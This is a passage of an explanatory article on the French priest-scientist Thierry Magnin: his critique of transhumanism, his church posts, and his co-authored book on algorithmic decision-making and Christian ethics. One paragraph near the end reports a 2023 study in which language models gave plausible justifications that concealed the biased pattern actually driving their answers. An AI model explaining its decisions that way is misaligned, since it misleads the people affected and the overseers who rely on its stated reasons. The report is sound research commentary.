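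This advice is sensible but gives a regulator little to apply. It leaves open whether the student may use the device if rivals cannot afford one, and who decides whether the support was good enough. Magnin also treats two kinds of brain stimulation as one, though their risks differ. He gives transcranial electrical stimulation as an example of the deep brain stimulation that helps people with Parkinson's disease. For deep stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain, while a transcranial device passes a weak current through the scalp. A student would use a transcranial device, which is much less dangerous, but studies of its effect on healthy people's memory have given mixed results.

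### From biology to ethics

According to Magnin, respecting living things means taking care of their vulnerability, because vulnerability is essential to life. But we can't decide what to protect from how organisms work alone. Malaria parasites and tumours also combine robustness with openness to change, and plasticity helps tumours resist drugs, yet doctors rightly try to destroy both. Magnin's argument for a duty of care therefore needs a premise about what is good for human beings. He takes it from Christianity, in which a person's greatness can appear even in weakness. Readers who don't share that premise can still accept the practical warning that altering one biological function in isolation may upset others.

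His claim that extreme robustness makes a being less alive is also doubtful. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives about a thousand times the radiation dose that would kill a person, and it is as alive as any other bacterium. Robustness also does not always hinder adaptation. In a 2008 study of how RNA molecules fold, the biologist Andreas Wagner found that the shapes most tolerant of mutation could also give rise to the greatest variety of new shapes. Many different sequences fold into such a shape, so a population can spread out among them without harm and reach more new shapes through a single mutation.

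The word "vulnerability" is more of a problem because its meaning shifts. In the biological part of the article, it means openness to influence, apart from any illness. In the later pages, Magnin writes about physical and mental decline, disability, suffering and error, and about disabled people who have found more life within their weakness. He notes that other disciplines define the term differently, but he still moves from one sense to the other. Someone can reasonably want to keep the openness and lose the harm. With a vaccine, for example, the immune system learns from contact with something foreign, which makes the body harder to hurt. An argument for protecting the capacity to learn therefore doesn't justify accepting deafness or dementia.

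Some of the devices Magnin admires also depend on plasticity and extend what it can do. A cochlear implant delivers a crude signal that the brain must learn to interpret, and children born deaf generally learn to speak better if they receive one in their first years. A drug might also restore lost plasticity. In a small trial published in 2013, Judit Gervain and colleagues gave healthy men valproate, an epilepsy medicine, while they practised recognising musical notes, a skill adults rarely acquire. The men did better on valproate than on a placebo. The effect would need confirming in larger trials, and a brain that became too changeable might lose what it had already learned. But a safe drug that restored plasticity would, by Magnin's own standard, make a person more alive.

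The introduction to Besnier (2023) distinguishes three kinds of posthuman: cyborgs full of electronics, people with altered genomes, and minds that have left the body to become software. Magnin's argument works best against the third. A mind reduced to a fixed program would lack the exchange between body and experience that he describes, but a woman whose altered genes protected her from heart disease would still have it.

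### Replies and reception

Magnin joined many other French critics of transhumanism. According to La Vie des idées (2018), the movement had received little properly philosophical analysis, and the authors who had attempted it, Besnier among them, were very critical. Magnin therefore took his picture of transhumanism partly from an opponent, Besnier. In February 2018 *Projet*, a journal founded by French Jesuits, published a review of Magnin's book, *Thierry Magnin, Penser l'humain au temps de l'homme augmenté* (Cassou-Mounat, 2018). The issue was about how to measure living well, a theme related to the book's objection to judging people by performance.

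The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, the best-known philosophical defender of transhumanism, had answered arguments of this type before Magnin wrote. In 2006 he and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test. Under this test, anyone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower a human trait must explain why the present level is the best one, since the objection may come only from attachment to the way things are. The test fits Magnin's case closely because he thinks that too much robustness and too much vulnerability are both harmful, but gives no reason to believe that people now have the right amount. The French live over thirty years longer on average than they did in 1900, and few people would say this has made them less human.

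Magnin could reply that evolution has set the balance, and that nobody understands the body well enough to adjust it. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg took up this point in 2009. They agreed that the organism is extremely complex, and suggested asking of each enhancement why evolution had not already produced it. Sometimes there is a good answer; for example, a memory that used more energy might have been a burden when food was scarce, but would be little burden today. Where no such answer exists, they advised caution. They accept much of Magnin's biology and use it to judge proposals one at a time. Bostrom also counts the capacity to enjoy life and respond to other people among those worth enhancing, so the charge that transhumanists care only about performance does not apply to him.

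The deeper disagreement is about what people should hope for. *De l'humain au posthumain* (Bourgois, 2017) describes the posthuman as a utopia whose supporters look to technology to free humanity from determinism. Magnin also wants people to outgrow their biological conditioning, but through learning and relationships. He follows the Swiss priest Maurice Zundel, who taught that people are born with a "prefabricated" self, made by nature and ancestry, and become free persons by receiving from others and giving in return. A cyborg that needed nobody would lack this exchange, however well it performed. The claim rests more on Zundel's faith and ordinary experience than on epigenetics, and it doesn't rule out extending life or improving memory.

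## The bishops' conference, Lille and the book on algorithms

Magnin was still rector in Lyon when the French bishops chose him to run their national office. They voted in November 2018 at Lourdes, at an assembly dominated by the abuse of children by priests. The bishops listened to victims on the first day. Before leaving, they committed to an independent commission and to further measures of their own, according to the Conférence des évêques de France.

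Jean-Marc Sauvé, a former head of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, led the commission. In October 2021 it estimated that clergy and members of religious orders had abused about 216,000 minors since 1950. Magnin, who is not a bishop, had no vote on creating the commission, and he had left office a year before it reported.

### A year at the bishops' conference

The secretary general directs the conference's staff in Paris, prepares the bishops' meetings and carries out their decisions. He has no authority over the dioceses, since each bishop answers to the Pope for his own. In 2025 the Catholic news site Riposte catholique listed six divisions under the office: institutional affairs, Christian initiation and life, resources, dialogue with society, communication, and the people who work for the Church, which also handles abuse prevention. The secretary general accompanies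 the conference's leaders on their annual visit to the Pope, as Magnin's successor, Hugues de Woillemont, did in December 2020, according to Catholicanada's *France* (2020).

Magnin started on 1 July 2019, the same day as the conference's new president, Archbishop Éric de Moulins-Beaufort of Reims. That November the bishops agreed in principle to pay victims of abuse a fixed sum. In March 2020 the Covid lockdown stopped public Masses, which resumed only after the Conseil d'État ruled on 18 May that a total ban on gatherings for worship was disproportionate. These were decisions by bishops and judges, so they give an idea of Magnin's workload but not of his opinions.

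Magnin stayed at the bishops' conference for fourteen months at most. In July 2020 the bishop of Saint-Étienne announced that Magnin would go to the Université Catholique de Lille from 1 September and also have a task on science and faith linked to the conference. The notice, in the diocesan letter that opens with Bataille (2020), *L'histoire se poursuit*, gives no reason for the move. The extra task suggests that Magnin and the conference parted on good terms, but it doesn't show whose idea the departure was.

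The term was short. In March 2023 the bishops gave Woillemont a second term of three years (Conférence des évêques de France, 2023). He too left early, though only by about a year, to run L'Œuvre d'Orient, a charity for Christians in the Middle East and elsewhere. Father Christophe Le Sourt replaced him (Conférence des évêques de France, *Le père Christophe Le Sourt nommé nouveau Secrétaire général*, 2025).

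### Deputy head in Lille

In Lille, Magnin was "Président-Recteur délégué aux Humanités", one of two deputies to Patrick Scauflaire, an engineer and permanent deacon who became president-rector in 2020. According to the Université Catholique de Lille's 2024 organisation chart, Magnin's title by then also covered student life. The chart lists separate managers for student housing, sport, health and the chaplaincy.

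The university in Lille is far larger than the one in Lyon. In 2025 it had 42,000 students in five faculties and seventeen schools and institutes, plus hospitals and care homes with nearly 2,000 beds and places. It is a federation whose members have votes in the general assembly in proportion to their size, according to its *Governance and organization*. As rector in Lyon, Magnin had set each department's spending limit, but a deputy in Lille had to rely much more on persuasion.

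He also did research there, in a chair devoted to science, technosciences and faith "in the age of integral ecology". Integral ecology is Pope Francis's term, from the 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, for treating damage to nature and damage to society as one problem. The chair's main product was a book on algorithms that Magnin wrote with Pierre Giorgini, a telecommunications engineer who had led the university before Scauflaire.

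### From causes to correlations

Bayard published Giorgini and Magnin's *Vers une civilisation de l'algorithme?* in October 2021, with the subtitle "un regard chrétien sur un défi éthique". The title of the Brazilian translation, *Entrando na civilização de algoritmos*, drops the question mark and presents the entry into such a civilisation as already under way. The bioethicist Márcio Fabri dos Anjos, who introduces this edition, credits the two men with expertise in genetic engineering and theology, although neither is a geneticist. Giorgini and Magnin write as "we" and do not sign separate chapters, so no single argument can safely be credited to Magnin alone. Only the afterword, by Jérôme Vignon, has a separate author.

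Giorgini and Magnin start with complex systems, such as a living cell or an economy, in which so many quantities interact that scientists cannot write down and solve the equations. Given enough data, learning programs can predict what such a system will do next without solving these equations, by finding correlations between the quantities. At first the program assists a scientist who has a theory. Later it becomes the "pilot", and the scientist follows its predictions without knowing why they come true. Giorgini and Magnin think this habit is spreading from biotechnology to economics, finance and the running of society.

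They think this is leading to an "algorithmic civilisation", in which people no longer demonstrate what is true and just. Instead, the statistics of learning machines reveal it, and it imposes itself. The authors admit that they deliberately chose a strong word in "civilisation". They start from a dictionary definition, which describes it as the opinions and customs that arise from industry, religion, the arts and science, and add digital technology to the list. They mean that people's whole relation to reality is changing, not just the methods of a few laboratories.

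Their emblematic example is AlphaGo, the program that in 2017 beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go. They attribute the win to its ability to calculate more combinations, faster and more accurately. This explanation understates their case, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for any computer to search. AlphaGo had learned from earlier games, many of them against itself, to estimate which moves were promising and who was ahead, and it searched only the lines that looked best. Nobody could state the rule behind those estimates, but anyone could verify the program's strength by counting the territory at the end of a game to see who had won.

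The worry about prediction without explanation is in tension with Magnin's earlier books, which treated the same feature of quantum physics as a limit that a scientist should accept and even welcome, but there is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Although physicists lack a picture of what lies behind quantum theory, they have the theory itself, a few equations that any student can read, apply to a new case and try to refute. Users of a large learning program have no such theory, because the program contains millions or billions of adjusted numbers, and even its designers learn little from reading them.

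### A worked case: bacteria in the gut

One of the book's examples is the use of AI on diseases linked to gut bacteria. The following figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 have type 2 diabetes, and 150 of those take metformin, the usual first drug for it. A certain bacterium thrives in 90 per cent of the people who take metformin and in 10 per cent of everyone else.

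A program that searches for correlations will find a strong one between the bacterium and diabetes. The bacterium thrives in 135 of the treated patients, 5 of the untreated ones and 80 of the 800 healthy people. Of these 220 people, 140 (64 per cent) have diabetes, compared with 20 per cent of the whole group, so the bacterium looks like an excellent warning sign.

The bacterium is no help in finding people with untreated diabetes. Without the 150 people on metformin, 850 remain, and 50 of them, or 5.9 per cent, are ill. The bacterium thrives in 85 of the 850, and 5 of those are ill, which is also 5.9 per cent. It was a sign of metformin use, and killing it would do nothing for the disease.

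Kristoffer Forslund and colleagues found this kind of confusion in real data in 2015. Earlier studies had disagreed about how diabetes changes the gut's bacteria. The diabetes drug metformin explained much of what they had reported, although a weaker link to the disease itself remained. The case supports Giorgini and Magnin's insistence on causes. The researchers also caught the mistake by ordinary means, because they knew who was taking the drug and compared similar groups.

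The authors' contrast between cause and correlation leaves out the many cases in which people know that something works but not how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives a treatment, so the two groups should differ in nothing else that matters, and a clear difference in results is evidence that the treatment caused it, even if nobody knows the mechanism. Researchers can test a program's advice in the same way, by letting chance decide which doctors receive it and comparing how their patients fare. Magnin spent two decades looking for the mechanism by which steel cracks, so it is understandable that he values that kind of explanation. But evidence that something works is often enough to justify acting, even without an explanation.

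### Whether machines still demonstrate the true

The clearest counterexample to the book's claim about truth comes from mathematics, five years after the book appeared. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. About 45 per cent came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

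Lean is a language in which a mathematician or a machine writes out every step of a proof. A small program checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the whole proof if one step fails. The result's authority comes from the proof, whether the author found it by insight, by luck or by the statistics of a learning machine, and sceptics can run the check on their own computers. This is a stricter standard of proof than most human mathematicians have ever practised.

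Some of the worry remains. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written in code, but a person must still make sure that this statement matches the intended theorem. A correct proof can also be so long or strange that its readers learn little about why the theorem holds. That is close to Giorgini and Magnin's complaint about predicting without understanding, but it gives no reason to doubt that the result is true.

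The natural sciences are less clear-cut, but experiments can still show whether a prediction is right. AlphaFold, which DeepMind made after AlphaGo, predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It fits the authors' description of data-driven science well because it gives the final shape without explaining how the protein folds. In 2020 the organisers of a regular competition tested it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. Most of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. Biologists trusted AlphaFold because it had passed a test that could have shown its predictions to be wrong.

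### Decisions about people

The claim about justice is much stronger, because there is often no such test. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend. The program flags 50 people, 40 of whom will reoffend. In a second group of 100, 20 will reoffend. The program flags 20 people, 16 of whom will reoffend.

In both groups, 80 per cent of the program's flags are correct, and it flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend. But in the first group it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who will not reoffend, or 20 per cent, and in the second only 4 of 80, or 5 per cent. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2016 that no program that makes mistakes can equalise all three measures when two groups reoffend at different rates.

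Somebody must therefore choose which kind of equality matters most, even with more data. This goes further than Giorgini and Magnin, who fear that statistics will come to settle what is just, because it means that statistics cannot settle it. When officials present a score as the answer, they or whoever designed the program have already made a moral choice and hidden it in the calculation.

In January 2021, just before the book came out, the Dutch government resigned over the tax authority's handling of childcare benefit. The authority had used a machine-learning program to decide which claims its staff should examine, and the program gave claimants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. Staff could see that a score was high but not why. For small errors, officials ordered parents to repay entire allowances, often tens of thousands of euros, and thousands of families fell into debt.

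Some of the injustice would have happened with paper files, because officials chose the harshest reading of the law and for years the courts let them. The program added a suspicion that nobody could explain, so the parents had nothing to rebut and the verdict imposed itself without demonstration.

The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes, had already addressed this danger in June 2018. It ruled that a public authority may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The ruling makes the algorithmic civilisation look less inevitable than the book's language suggests. But under a weak reading of the ruling, an official could comply by approving two hundred scores a day, and the Dutch staff were also formally in charge.

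Today's language models complicate matters in a way the 2021 book could not have dealt with, because they can write fluent reasons for a decision for anyone who asks. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions rearranged so that the right answer was always "A". The models began to favour A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. A family refused a benefit might now receive a fluent explanation that had little to do with the real reason for the refusal, and this could be harder to contest than a bare number because it looks like a demonstration.

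### The answer from Christian social thought

Giorgini and Magnin read the Bible as making human beings co-creators with God, which gives invention a good place in the world, so they do not ask people to give up the technology. They discuss Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist who thought humanity was forming a shared layer of mind around the Earth and would grow more personal through it. They also discuss Jacques Ellul, a French Protestant who believed that technology had become a system with its own momentum, which people served while imagining that they controlled it. They draw on Teilhard to explain why they want to take part in the digital revolution, and on Ellul to explain why they don't trust it to turn out well.

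For moral judgement they go back to the Covenant, the bond of mutual promises between God and a people. They want to replace a defensive ethics, in which people wait for an invention and then ask what to forbid, with a "proactive" one, which would have to begin while engineers are still choosing what to build. They end the book by proposing seven ethical foundations for digital technosciences, which they draw from integral ecology and from Christian social thought, the Church's teaching on work, property and politics.

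The Dutch affair is a fair test of that tradition, and two of its long-standing principles apply directly. Subsidiarity means that a higher authority should not take over what people closer to the matter can do well, so a caseworker who knows the family should have the power to overrule the score. The preferential option for the poor means judging a policy first by its effect on the poorest people. By that standard, wrongly accusing a poor family is worse than missing a small fraud, which gives the program's designers a reason to choose one error rate over another. Neither principle determines how many missed frauds are too many, but officials who apply them have to argue about the choice openly, which they would not have to do if they relied on the statistics alone.

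The authors think readers outside the Church can use some of this advice, because they regard Western agnostic humanism as a secular form of the Christian view of the person. Historians dispute how much humanism owes to Christianity, but the practical advice does not depend on the answer, since an atheist and a bishop can want a caseworker with real authority for the same reasons.

### Retirement and later work

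Magnin has also written a book on faith and neuroscience, a subject he had approached in 2017 through the brain's ability to rewire itself. On 1 July 2025 the Université Catholique de Lille (2025) announced his retirement, and Franck Dubois took over the humanities. In the announcement, the university credited Magnin with putting the human person, ethical thought and interdisciplinary work at its heart, but named no particular project.

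It adds that he would continue his ministry "dans le diocèse" as delegate for Christian social thought, without naming the diocese. This may mean Lille, since he is not among the Saint-Étienne appointments that took effect that September. But the same issue of the Saint-Étienne letter, which opens with Bataille (2025), *La conversation dans l'Esprit*, lists him as a guest at HOPE, a diocesan gathering for which more than 3,600 people had already registered.

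On 27 January 2026 Magnin led a training session for the bishops' conference titled "Introduction à l'IA en Église". The Diocèse de Vannes (2026) cites it in a magazine dossier on artificial intelligence, alongside the Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et nova*, which holds that AI should complement human intelligence, not replace its richness. The dossier is dated 18 May, so it does not cover the Church's most important document on the subject, which came out a week later.

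Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, on 15 May 2026. The date was the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on workers and capital that founded modern Catholic social teaching. By choosing it, he placed AI within the tradition that Giorgini and Magnin had drawn on for their ethics five years earlier. The Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that the Pope spoke at the launch on 25 May. Magnin does not seem to have published a comment on the encyclical.
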